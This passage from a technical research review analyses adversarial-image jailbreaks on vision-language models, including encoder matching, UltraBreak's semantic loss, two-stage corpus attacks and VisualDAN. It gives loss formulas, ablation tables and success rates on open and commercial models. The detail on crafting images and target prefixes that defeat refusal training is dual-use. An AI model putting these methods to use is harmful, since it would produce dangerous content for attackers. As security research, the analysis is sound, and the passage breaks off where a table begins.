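Other work supports this explanation. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* tested a cipher that spells out a harmful instruction in visual symbols, with no gradient optimization. The visual cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. Moving the harmful content into the image was apparently enough to get past some refusals.

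Encoder matching also conveys objects much better than instructions. When Shayegani and colleagues used pictures of written instructions as targets, such as one to talk like a pirate, LLaVA followed them between 0% and 21% of the time with ordinary sampling, and between 3% and 79% with almost no randomness. They point out that CLIP learned mostly from pictures of real things, and that VLM training teaches a model to describe pictures, not to follow instructions in them. LLaVA often failed to follow an instruction even when they showed it the target picture itself. A general instruction to comply with every request would face the same obstacles.

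If the image supplies only a subject, the attack should do worse on requests that don't centre on something one can draw. Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) reran it across SafeBench's ten topics in *Con Instruction*, counting a success if any of five answers was harmful and relevant. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, two versions of the attack succeeded on 24.4% and 28.8% of requests, compared with 32.6% for typing the request. On the 13-billion-parameter version, they succeeded on 35.2% and 41.8%, compared with 23.8% for typing. Geng and colleagues think splitting a request can change or weaken its meaning, and that models struggle to interpret a complex picture as the missing half.

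However, Shayegani and colleagues report two effects that would suggest a broader loss of restraint, although their paper illustrates them only with examples. An image matched to a picture of bombs and grenades also led the model to produce racist text and content about self-harm, depending on the prompt. After one harmful answer, the model tended to comply with openly harmful follow-up questions. The harmful answer already in the conversation could have caused this second effect, with or without the image.

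They also took 12 requests from AdvBench and replaced the dangerous item with "the objects in the image". LLaVA complied 77% to 98% of the time. A few of these requests are harmful whatever the objects are, because they still mention an attack on a crowd or an aircraft, and LLaVA complied with those at least 81% of the time. If LLaVA had merely failed to notice a forbidden subject, it should still have refused them. However, they report no compliance rate for the same requests with an ordinary picture, and this early version of LLaVA may have refused very little anyway.

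A better test would pair the optimized image with typed harmful requests on unrelated subjects, then repeat the requests with the undisguised target image and with an ordinary photograph. If the optimized image and the target both raised compliance above the level seen with the photograph, harmful pictures would weaken refusal by themselves. If only the optimized image did, the optimization would have had some effect beyond matching the target.

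### Why words make a poor target

CLIP places pictures and captions in the same embedding space but in separate regions, so a harmful phrase may be a less effective target than a harmful picture. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this separation the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length one and found that the average picture and the average caption were 0.82 apart.

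CLIP's training loss does not require a picture to be close to its caption. For picture $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Subtracting the same amount from every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. The right caption only has to be closer than the wrong ones.

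Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoders' random starting weights. Each untrained encoder maps its inputs into a narrow cone, the two cones point in different directions, and training keeps them apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, found that the contrastive loss can create a gap even when both encoders start with identical weights. They trained two such encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At low temperatures, the embeddings overlapped at first and then separated. CLIP's temperature also falls to a low value during training.

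The gap doesn't stop an optimizer from reaching a text target. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) optimized photographs to match either a caption or a picture generated from that caption. With one CLIP encoder, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.31 to their captions. Photographs optimized towards the pictures reached 0.30, but those optimized towards the captions reached 0.57, a closer match than the generated pictures themselves.

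This closeness did not help when the researchers showed the images to VLMs and compared the models' descriptions with the target caption. On MiniGPT-4 the similarity was 0.417 for ordinary photographs, 0.443 for images matched to the caption and 0.522 for images matched to the picture. The picture target did better on all six VLMs, though on LLaVA neither target had much effect. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the text target causes overfitting. Shayegani and colleagues similarly attribute their 0.7% to the image ending up far from where real pictures lie, so that the language model can't interpret it.

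The number of vectors may matter too. CLIP condenses a caption into a single vector, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 vectors per image to its language model. An image could match the caption's vector even if those 576 vectors carry little of the caption's meaning.

Text targets do work on systems that read the shared embedding directly. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates above 99% when the task was to assign an input to the class with the nearest embedding. So the difficulty with VLMs probably comes from what the language model has learned to read. More recent attacks on commercial models still depend mainly on picture targets. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds. In two tests, its success rates were 75% and 70% without the text target, and 27% and 22%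 without the picture target.

### Putting the whole instruction into the image

An attacker can also target a point after the encoder, by matching the image to the vectors that the language model uses for typed words. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) report that this approach failed for them. They attribute the failure to the modality gap and to a mismatch in size, since one of their models compresses a whole image into a single vector the same size as the vector for one text token.

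Geng and colleagues made the idea work two years later. Their loss is

$$L(x) = D\big(\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}_v(x)),\ T(r)\big),$$

where $T(r)$ is the series of token embeddings for a harmful request $r$, and $D$ measures the distance between those and an equal number of the image's vectors. The attacker needs the encoder, the projector and the table of token embeddings, but none of the language model's layers.

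The choice of $D$ made a large difference. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with AdvBench requests and no typed text, the success rate was 1.8% with Euclidean distance alone, 2.4% with cosine similarity alone, and 27.5% with both. The earlier failure may therefore have been due as much to the loss as to the gap.

Geng and colleagues judged separately whether a model recognized the instruction and whether it complied. They counted a refusal as recognition, because a model has to recognize an instruction to refuse it. The table shows the results on AdvBench in per cent for images sent without typed text, again counting the best of five answers.

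| Model | Request typed: complied | Request in image: recognized | Request in image: complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 15.6 | 42.7 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 2.7 | 91.7 | 74.2 |
| InternVL (13B) | 8.5 | 80.6 | 30.9 |
| InternVL (34B) | 4.3 | 86.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3 | 83.4 | 59.2 |

InternVL 13B recognized four-fifths of the requests but complied with fewer than a third, so recognizing a request doesn't guarantee compliance. Still, all five models complied more often with the image than with the typed words. In the larger LLaVA, a classifier that detects unsafe requests from the model's internal state was 87.2% accurate on typed requests and 72.4% on the image versions. The image seems to convey the meaning while weakening the signal that the request is harmful.

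Success rose further when the researchers added typed text that left out the harmful subject, such as a hypothetical character asking for a detailed list. On the smaller LLaVA, this raised recognition from 42.7% to 80.6% and compliance from 27.5% to 72.0%. Some of that gain comes from the text, which is itself a jailbreaking technique.

Optimization may not be necessary to deliver the request. FigStep, an older attack that prints the request as legible text in a picture, beat the text-free version of Con Instruction on all five models on SafeBench, scoring 82.6% against 62.8% on the larger LLaVA. A filter can't simply read the optimized image, which is an advantage over FigStep. Each image carries only one request, so these results aren't evidence for or against universality.

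### Encoder matching on newer models

Zini and colleagues measured how well encoder matching changes newer VLMs' descriptions of an image. They randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 target photographs, then altered each image to minimize the mean squared difference between its embedding and its target's. Each VLM described the altered image in one sentence, and a language model judged whether the description fitted the target. The study did not test jailbreaks and used no harmful requests. The table gives success rates in per cent at three limits on the pixel changes.

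| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.2 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 20.9 | 47.1 | 27.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 25.0 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 1.6 |

When the attack only had to make the description wrong, it succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Removing an image's meaning is evidently much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, as a jailbreak by encoder matching must do.

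Images can influence Phi-3.5-Vision despite the 2% result. An image that Rahmatullaev and colleagues trained on many agreeing phrases was highly effective on it. The two attacks had different goals and limits, but the contrast suggests that resistance to encoder matching doesn't predict resistance to other objectives.

Encoder matching can also work on closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Success in this line of work also usually means that the model's description of the image changed. In the protocol that *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) follows, the attacked model describes both the altered image and the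 target picture, and the attack succeeds if GPT-4o scores the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. Such a match would produce a jailbreak only if the model answers harmful questions about the target picture when shown it directly.

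## Does rewarding similar meaning work better than rewarding exact words?

Rewarding similar meaning seems to help an image work on other models, but only when the optimizer also limits what the image can look like. Most of the evidence comes from one attack, UltraBreak, which *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduced in February 2026. Replacing its semantic loss with the usual exact-word loss lowered average success on models other than the surrogate from 71.83% to 55.80%. The full attack had little or no effect on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

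### The objection to exact words

A model can comply with a request in many ways, but the usual likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy, rewards only one exact wording. Suppose the target begins with "Sure" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.05. That word adds 3.0 nats to the loss, whether most of the remaining probability goes to "Certainly" or to "Sorry". The loss therefore doesn't favor an image that already makes the model agree in other words. Zou and colleagues saw this problem with full answers and targeted only the opening, but this still rewards exact words.

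Geisler and colleagues found that a text attack can make an agreeing opening likely and still fail. They also expect developers to train new models specifically against the popular openings. *TAO-Attack* (2026), also about text attacks, reports that optimizing towards a fixed opening often leaves traces of refusal or produces text that only looks harmful.

Geisler and colleagues' alternative, which rewards sampled answers for harmfulness, raised the success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 35% to 73% for Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% for Llama 2 7B. In one run that they traced, the agreeing opening became more likely at first, then less likely once the model's most probable answer was harmful, so the attack was succeeding in another way. The same judge was used to guide the search and to score its success, so some of the gain could come from answers that happen to suit that judge.

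### Comparing embeddings instead of words

UltraBreak keeps teacher forcing rather than sampling answers. It also keeps an affirmative-prefix target, an opening that agrees to list steps and restates the request, but changes how the loss compares the model's output with that target.

At each position $t$, the model assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. UltraBreak multiplies each token's embedding $e(v)$ by its probability and adds up the results:

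$$\mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, e(v).$$

This expected embedding changes smoothly with the image, because it averages over all tokens instead of picking one. The loss is its cosine distance from a weighted mix of the current and upcoming target tokens $y_j$, averaged over the $T$ positions:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\mu_t,\ \textstyle\sum_{j \ge t} w_{t,j}\, e(y_j)\big)\Big).$$

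The weights $w_{t,j}$ at each position add up to one. (UltraBreak also adds a little random noise to the target embeddings, so that the image aims at a small neighbourhood around each one.)

To see how the semantic loss differs from cross-entropy, suppose that all embeddings have the same length, "Certainly" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "Sure", and "Sorry" has a similarity of zero with both. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 5%, "Certainly" 90% and "Sorry" 5%. If the target is "Sure" alone, the semantic loss is 0.09. Swapping the probabilities of "Certainly" and "Sorry" raises it to 0.90, while cross-entropy stays at 3.0 nats. Real embeddings are less simple, and those for words of agreement and refusal may be fairly similar because both kinds of word often open a reply.

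The mix of upcoming tokens lets the model skip ahead, for example by starting its list of steps without saying "Sure" first. But the team found that fixed weights often made training unstable. If every later token counts at every position, an image can lower the loss by making the model give an answer that neither refuses nor addresses the request. UltraBreak therefore recalculates the weights during training with the attention formula from language models. A target token gets more weight if its embedding and position are similar to those of the model's current prediction. A temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the weight spreads, and at $\tau = 0$ all of it goes to the current token.

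The researchers acknowledge on their project page that their loss only approximates a sentence's meaning, because it works token by token. A word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but occupies only one position. A loss on whole sentences would have to work around the sampling step.

### How loose should the target be?

The value of $\tau$ affects the first token of the answer. At $\tau = 0$, the trained image made the model begin with "Sure" with 100% probability. With a moderate $\tau$, some of the probability moved to alternatives such as "1", which can start a numbered list of steps. When $\tau$ was too large, the most likely first token was a comma. Producing a comma early lowers the loss because the target contains one further on, but it doesn't help make the model comply.

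The result at $\tau = 0$ suggests that comparing embeddings isn't enough to free the model from exact wording. A near-synonym gets partial credit, but the loss is still lowest when all the probability is on the exact target token. The flexibility seems to come mainly from letting the model match later parts of the target.

### Why transfer needed both parts

UltraBreak also restricts the image. At every step, it pastes the image onto a blank background at a random position, angle and size, so the pattern has to work in many arrangements. It limits extreme pixel values and penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting images contain shapes that resemble letters. The researchers suspect these transfer well because most VLMs learn to read text in pictures, but they didn't test this directly.

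They trained one image per version on a surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using 50 SafeBench requests that they excluded from the test set. The table gives the success rate (%) on the surrogate and the average across four other models: Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and GLM-4.1V.

| Version | SafeBench, surrogate | SafeBench, other models | AdvBench, surrogate | AdvBench, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
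| Full method | 81.59 | 71.83 | 72.69 | 57.64 |
| Exact-word loss instead | 72.38 | 55.80 | 57.69 | 40.15 |
| Semantic loss without image constraints | 89.84 | 51.99 | 63.27 | 29.86 |
| Semantic loss without adaptive weights | 68.25 | 57.54 | 47.50 | – |
| Text only, no image | 15.87 | 40.79 | 10.19 | 26.01 |

(The missing average is unreliable because two of the four rates behind it are identical to the SafeBench rates for the same models, probably through a copying error. The text-only average for AdvBench is the mean of the four models' rates, because the paper's own figure of 25.48 doesn't match them.)

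The image optimized without the constraints seems to have overfitted to the surrogate, Qwen2-VL. On SafeBench, it did better than the full method on the surrogate but much worse on other models, perhaps because it relied on fine details that only Qwen2-VL responds to. On AdvBench, it did worse even on the surrogate, so it may also have overfitted to SafeBench-style requests.

The constraints prevent much of this, but they also leave fewer images that work, and these are harder for the optimizer to find. With the exact-word loss, success fell on both the surrogate and other models. According to the researchers, the optimizer gets stuck in local minima, while the semantic loss gives it more ways to make progress. So the constraints push the optimizer towards patterns that other models also respond to, and the semantic loss helps it find them.

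Without its adaptive weights, the semantic loss had little advantage over the exact-word loss. On SafeBench, this version scored less than two percentage points higher on other models and four points lower on the surrogate.

The ablation didn't include the exact-word loss without constraints, so it doesn't show how much the semantic loss would help an unconstrained image. It also didn't include several images per version, so it's unclear how much the rates would vary from run to run.

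The gains also varied widely around the average. On SafeBench, switching from exact words to the semantic loss raised success from 20.32% to 60.32% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 56.83% to 72.70% on Qwen-VL-Chat. Success rose only 6 points on GLM-4.1V and 3 on LLaVA-1.6, which had little room to rise. The two Qwen models account for 87% of the total gain. They come from the same developer as the surrogate, although the researchers note that each had its own training pipeline. GLM-4.1V's 13-point gain on AdvBench is better evidence that the semantic loss helps across developers.

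### Is a smoother loss the reason?

The researchers think the semantic loss works better because it is smoother. They took partly trained images, shifted the pixels along two random directions and calculated the loss at each point on a grid. The exact-word loss rose and fell sharply and had low points scattered across the grid, while the semantic loss varied gradually. At $\tau = 0$, the semantic loss was almost as rugged as the exact-word loss, which again suggests that looking ahead in the target matters more than comparing embeddings.

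Such maps are weak evidence because they show only two of about 150,000 directions. A loss can also be smoother because it is easier to satisfy. The largest $\tau$ gave the smoothest landscape overall but also produced the useless comma.

Independent work supports the idea that images trained on exact words are fragile. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) trained images on LLaVA-1.5 with the target "Sure, here is" until the loss was close to zero. A pixel change of 0.03 in the worst direction then raised the loss above 0.28, enough to make the attack fail. Changing the model's weights by 0.0002 could also break the attack, and switching to another model is a far bigger change.

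Lin and colleagues made their images less fragile without changing the target. They trained each image to keep working when its early-layer features varied, and reduced its reliance on fine-grained patterns. On 100 harmful requests, with up to 100 images tried for each, this raised the success rate from 53% to 64% on Idefics3 and from 5% to 11% on Qwen2.5-VL. These gains are modest, but they show that the loss can be made flatter while still rewarding exact words.

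Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, found that low points of the exact-word loss aren't always isolated either. They trained two jailbreak images separately on Qwen3-VL-8B and blended one into the other in a straight line. Near the midpoint the loss reached 5.26, and only 12 of 21 sampled blends worked. When they optimized a curved path between the same two images, the loss never rose above 0.0001 and all 21 samples worked. A loss landscape can therefore look rugged along a straight line and still contain connected regions of successful images.

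### What the added text contributes

UltraBreak's success rates reflect both the image and the attacker's typed instruction to list steps and begin with a set phrase. The table separates the two effects, in per cent.

| Model | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, instruction | SafeBench, instruction and image | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, instruction | AdvBench, instruction and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
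| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 18.41 | 15.87 | 81.59 | 0.38 | 10.19 | 72.69 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86 | 51.11 | 72.70 | 1.92 | 10.38 | 71.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29 | 12.38 | 60.32 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 35.77 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.32 | 92.06 | 88.25 | 21.35 | 91.15 | 92.88 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03 | 7.62 | 66.03 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 30.00 |
| Average without surrogate | 40.88 | 40.79 | 71.83 | 6.35 | 26.01 | 57.64 |

The image contributed almost nothing to the attack's success on LLaVA-1.6. On AdvBench, the typed instruction alone raised the success rate from 21.35% to 91.15%. On SafeBench, the model complied slightly less often once the researchers added the image. The model's high scores reflect its weak refusals and its response to the typed instruction.

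The instruction raised attack success on some models and lowered it on others, so the SafeBench average did not change. On GLM-4.1V it cut success from 46.03% to 7.62%. Adding the image then raised the rate to 66.03%, which is 58 points higher than with the instruction alone but only 20 points higher than with no attack, the comparison an attacker would care about. On Qwen2.5-VL, the image accounted for the whole gain on SafeBench and nearly all of it on AdvBench.

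The researchers didn't pair the instruction with an ordinary picture, so some of the image's apparent effect could have nothing to do with the optimization. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a blank image showed that any picture can make refusal more or less likely. The effect probably doesn't depend on one opening phrase, since three different phrases gave results between 66% and 72% on GLM-4.1V.

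Many of the answers also seem to have had some practical value. AdvBench answers from the surrogate averaged 0.45 on StrongREJECT's evaluator, which scores answers from 0 to 1 partly on how specific and convincing they are. The average without an attack was zero. Scores on the other four models ranged from 0.19 for GLM-4.1V to 0.79 for LLaVA-1.6. But the researchers didn't report these scores for the exact-word version, so it is unclear whether the semantic loss produces more useful answers or just more answers that count as harmful. They also list failures in which the model refused outright, agreed and then refused, or wrote something irrelevant, with no consistent pattern across requests or models.

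### Commercial models

UltraBreak's average success rate on three small commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) was 32.26%, compared with 20% without an attack. For these tests, the researchers left out the most harmful requests and used a milder opening phrase.

On larger models, the effect disappeared. Success on GPT-5 went from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. All the rates in this test are multiples of 2%, which would fit a set of 50 requests. If so, GPT-5 gave one more harmful answer and Claude gave five fewer, and chance could explain both changes. The team didn't test the image and the instruction separately here, so either could have made Claude more likely to refuse.

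The researchers blame the difference in size between these models and the 7-billion-parameter surrogate. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target. But commercial models also differ in their safety training and may have separate filters, so size may not be the main obstacle.

Exact-word attacks did no better on models of that generation. Even with up to 100 images per request, Lin and colleagues' improved method succeeded on at most 3% of requests to GPT-5 and 5% to Claude Sonnet 4. On older models, Li and colleagues had more success with images that draw a VLM's attention away from its safety instructions. Their average success rates were 17% on GPT-4o (compared with 10% for a baseline image attack), 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (compared with 6%) and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro (compared with 12%).

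GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since been superseded, but later tests suggest that newer models are also vulnerable. In September and October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested images made on Qwen3-VL-8B against two newer models. On MM-SafetyBench, the images succeeded 41.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 47.05% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.25% and 19.71% for the printed-text attack FigStep. The underlying loss rewards exact words, and small classifiers trained on how other models respond to jailbreak images also guide the optimization towards images that those models are likely to answer harmfully.

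They report no success rates for plain requests on the two commercial models, so the effect of the images is hard to judge. MM-SafetyBench also includes topics such as financial and legal advice, where it is debatable whether an answer is harmful. (The UltraBreak team removed such topics from SafeBench for that reason.) On GPT-5.6, the success rate was 59.83% for financial advice but 20.56% for illegal activity.

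In the same study's better-controlled test on open models, the images succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma 3 12B, compared with about 5% for plain requests. Lin and colleagues' method, which also uses exact words and has no such classifiers, reached 66% and 75%. Transfer therefore doesn't require a semantic loss. However, these images were made for particular requests, whereas UltraBreak uses one image for all requests. In a smaller test of universality, a single image trained on 100 harmful sentences succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5-8B.

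Zhang and colleagues didn't test UltraBreak, and there is no well-known independent replication of it. Promptfoo's *UltraBreak Universal VLM Jailbreak* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws in language models, attributes its evidence to the original paper.

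## Does a lower loss or a mixture of targets mean a stronger jailbreak?

A lower loss makes a jailbreak stronger only up to a point, and that point depends on how often the target text leads to a real answer. Mixing targets can help, but in the best-documented mixture, the target text that agrees to the request produced most of the gain on its own. In another mixture, adding too much toxic text made the model comply less.

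### The image with the lowest loss

Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* that keeping the image with the lowest loss, the natural way to finish an attack, often doesn't give the most effective one. They paired harmful instructions with targets that included both harmful statements and agreeing replies, and saved images at many points during the optimization. When they plotted success against loss, the best results often came from images whose loss was somewhat above the minimum. They don't state how large the difference was.

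Hao and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss surface. New requests differ from the training requests, which shifts the surface slightly. An image in a sharp minimum, or narrow dip, may then have a high loss, while one in a flat minimum is barely affected. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that tiny changes can break an image trained to almost zero loss. But one of Hao and colleagues' results conflicts with their conclusion that flat minima need fewer images for the best success rate. Success stopped rising at about five images for two topics with sharp minima and at about nine for two topics with flat ones.

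Their full attack uses several images with a range of losses near the minimum. It raised success from 32.71% with plain text requests to 77.75% on MiniGPT-4, and from 39.83% to 82.80% on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. These figures are weak evidence of which loss is best, because the images also started from pictures that matched the topic of the request, and each request got several attempts. Images with different losses succeeded on different requests, so trying more of them would help even if the lowest-loss image were the best single choice. When a filter removed near-duplicate images and left only one, success on MiniGPT-4 fell by 22.99%, to about 55% if the drop is in percentage points or 60% if it is relative.

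### How the loss can fall without more compliance

The sharpness of a minimum isn't the only possible reason. Suppose the target is an agreeing opening $a$, and the model begins its answer with it with probability $p$. Let $s_a$ be the success rate among answers that begin this way and $s_o$ the rate among all others. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p\,s_a + (1-p)\,s_o, \qquad L = -\ln p.$$

If the optimizer cuts the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 nats, $p$ rises from 0.905 to 0.990. With $s_a$ and $s_o$ fixed, this can change the success rate by at most 8.5 percentage points. As the loss approaches zero, the success rate approaches $s_a$, even if $s_a$ is low.

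The loss also contains no term for $s_a$, so a change to the pixels can make the opening more likely while making a useful continuation less likely. The attack then becomes less likely to succeed as the loss falls. This may have happened with Bailey and colleagues' unconstrained image, which reproduced the opening without answering.

Zhu and colleagues sorted their 800 hand-labelled text attacks by final loss. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

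### Harmful sentences first, then agreement

One way to raise $s_a$ might be to add a second target that makes harmful content likelier. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, tried this in two stages. They first trained an image on the 66 sentences of the 2023 corpus attack, with the user's message empty. Then they trained the same image together with a text suffix $s$ towards agreeing openings $a_i$ that restate the requests $q_i$:

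$$\min_{x,\,s}\ -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x,\ q_i \,\Vert\, s),$$

where $\Vert$ attaches the suffix to the request. The second stage has no corpus term, so nothing in it keeps the harmful sentences likely. The corpus only provides the image from which the second stage starts.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on MiniGPT-4 with 100 new AdvBench requests. They judged the answers by hand and counted only relevant, useful ones as successes. Without an attack, the model complied with 37% of the requests. This rose to 50% with a text suffix alone and 64% with the corpus image alone. The table lists the success rates (%) of the versions that include an agreeing target.

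| Input optimized | Agreement only | Corpus, then agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 83 | 89 |
| Image and text suffix | 92 | 96 |

(The paper's text gives 88% instead of 89% for the two-stage image.)

An image trained only towards agreement achieved 46 of the 59 percentage points that the full attack gained. Starting from the corpus image added six points without the suffix and four with it, but differences this small could be chance on 100 requests, and the resulting two-stage image also went through thousands of extra optimization steps. The suffix added nine points to the agreement-only image and seven to the two-stage one, so the full attack's 96% doesn't measure what a jailbreak image can do alone.

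The ranking of the two single targets reversed when Wang and colleagues tested them on the 40 requests from the original corpus study, with five answers to each. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Category | No attack | Corpus image | Agreement image | Two-stage image and suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 30.8 | 81.5 | 66.2 | 87.7 |
| Disinformation | 53.3 | 82.2 | 64.4 | 95.6 |
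| Violence and crime | 57.3 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 98.7 |
| Hostility to humanity | 33.3 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 46.7 |

With the same split of requests as in the original study, the corpus image succeeded on about 82% of answers overall and the agreement image on 68%. The agreement image had an advantage on AdvBench because its training requests came from there, while the corpus resembles two of the categories in this table. The corpus image's result matches the original, so it is good independent evidence that the corpus attack works on MiniGPT-4.

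The 6.7% for hostility to humanity is probably one success in 15 answers. Wang and colleagues point out that most requests in this category are questions, whereas the agreement training used commands. If that explains the failure, the image was trained to make the model agree to commands more than to harmful requests in general.

The two images also typically failed in different ways. With the agreement image, the model might agree to the request and then write something harmless, while with the corpus image it might write something hateful that ignored the request. For example, when asked for a computer virus, the model with the corpus image called humans carriers of a virus.

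To study the suffix's role, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a second optimized image, which takes up 32 token positions instead of 20. Success on the 40 requests was about 74%, compared with 91% for the image and suffix. With two images, the model more often agreed twice or stopped after agreeing, so more optimized input did not mean more useful answers. But MiniGPT-4 was trained mostly on single images, and the unfamiliar two-image format may have contributed to the lower success rate.

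The second stage seems to have removed much of the corpus's specific effect. When the researchers paired each image with toxic sentence openings, the corpus image produced identity attacks in 18.1% of continuations, compared with 7.3% for the two-stage image and 6.4% for the agreement image. Even so, the two-stage image produced the most toxic text overall.

### The two-stage attack on newer models

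*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reran Wang and colleagues' attack in 2026, with Qwen2-VL as the surrogate. On SafeBench, the attack succeeded on 97.78% of requests to the surrogate but only 0.63% (two of 315) of requests to Qwen-VL-Chat, which complied with 22.86% without an attack. Five models other than the surrogate complied with an average of 20.00% of requests with the attack and 40.57% without it.

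The starting corpus image had scored just 0.95% on the surrogate, so nearly all of the attack's success must have come from the second stage. The rerun doesn't show how much of that came from the image and how much from the suffix. The suffix could also explain some of the drop on other models. Wang and colleagues, who also saw poor transfer, describe the suffix as close to gibberish and attribute the poor transfer to differences in architecture and tokenization. A suffix optimized for one model may confuse another, so the 0.63% isn't evidence that the image alone makes Qwen-VL-Chat refuse more.

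The attack's lead on the surrogate was also limited to SafeBench, the source of the training requests for both methods, where it beat UltraBreak by 16 points. It scored slightly lower than UltraBreak on AdvBench (70.00% vs. 72.69%) and MM-SafetyBench (54.76% vs. 57.26%).

### Agreement and harm in the same target

Liu and Tang (2025), in *VisualDAN*, combine agreement and harmful content in one target instead of training on them in turn. They put a randomly chosen agreeing opening $a_j$ before a harmful text $h_j$ and train the image to elicit both after a request $q_j$. The loss for each pair splits into two parts:

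$$-\log p(a_j h_j \mid x, q_j) = -\log p(a_j \mid x, q_j) - \log p(h_j \mid x, q_j, a_j).$$

The second part rewards harmful content after the agreement, which a prefix target leaves to chance.

MiniGPT-v2 complied with none of 40 requests when shown a blank image and with 92.5% of them when shown the trained image, according to a manual check. Across six models, success rates ranged from 60% to 92.5%. Success on MiniGPT-v2 rose as the limit on pixel changes loosened, from 22.5% at 32/255 to 65% at 64/255 and 92.5% with no limit. A looser limit allows a lower loss, and here it didn't cause the drop in success that Bailey and colleagues saw with their prefix target. Varied openings and target text that continues past the agreement may have prevented that drop, although the two teams attacked different models.

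Liu and Tang also trained an image on AdvBench without their added openings and report that it was clearly less effective. But AdvBench's standard targets already begin with "Sure", so if they used those, both images were trained on targets that open with agreement. They didn't test the openings without the harmful text, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly how a mixture can go wrong. They added increasing numbers of toxic sentences to the training set and measured the percentage of MiniGPT-v2's outputs that were toxic, according to Perspective API, and the percentage of requests it fulfilled, according to GPT-4. An answer counted as fulfilling a request only if it addressed the request and gave specific harmful advice or explanation.

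| Toxic sentences added | Toxic outputs | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 60.0 |
| 500 | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 38.5 | 85.0 |
| 2,000 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| 3,000 | 53.0 | 27.5 |

Toxicity rose throughout, but compliance collapsed after 1,000 sentences, and the model began to write abuse unrelated to the request. Each toxic sentence adds its own term to the loss, so agreement makes up a smaller share of what the optimizer works on. Liu and Tang warn that toxicity varied even between images trained with the same number of toxic sentences, which makes the exact turning point unreliable. The fall from 85.0% to 27.5% is probably too large to be chance, since it would mean 11 fulfilled requests out of 40 instead of 34. (Kim and colleagues' mixture of losses also had a best weight on LLaVA-1.5, but going past it cost little.)

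### Choosing an opening for the answers it leads to

An attacker can also look for a better single target instead of adding a second one. Zhu and colleagues keep a prefix target but select the prefix separately for each model and request. They generate candidate prefixes with models that lack safety training, place each one at the start of the attacked model's answer, let the model finish the answer several times, and have a judge score the results. They favour prefixes that often lead to complete, relevant answers, which raises $s_a$, and to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, which makes a low loss easier to reach.

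Their experiments with text suffixes of two lengths show how much the selection matters. A longer suffix gives the optimizer more freedom and generally reached a lower loss with either target. The table gives percentage success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

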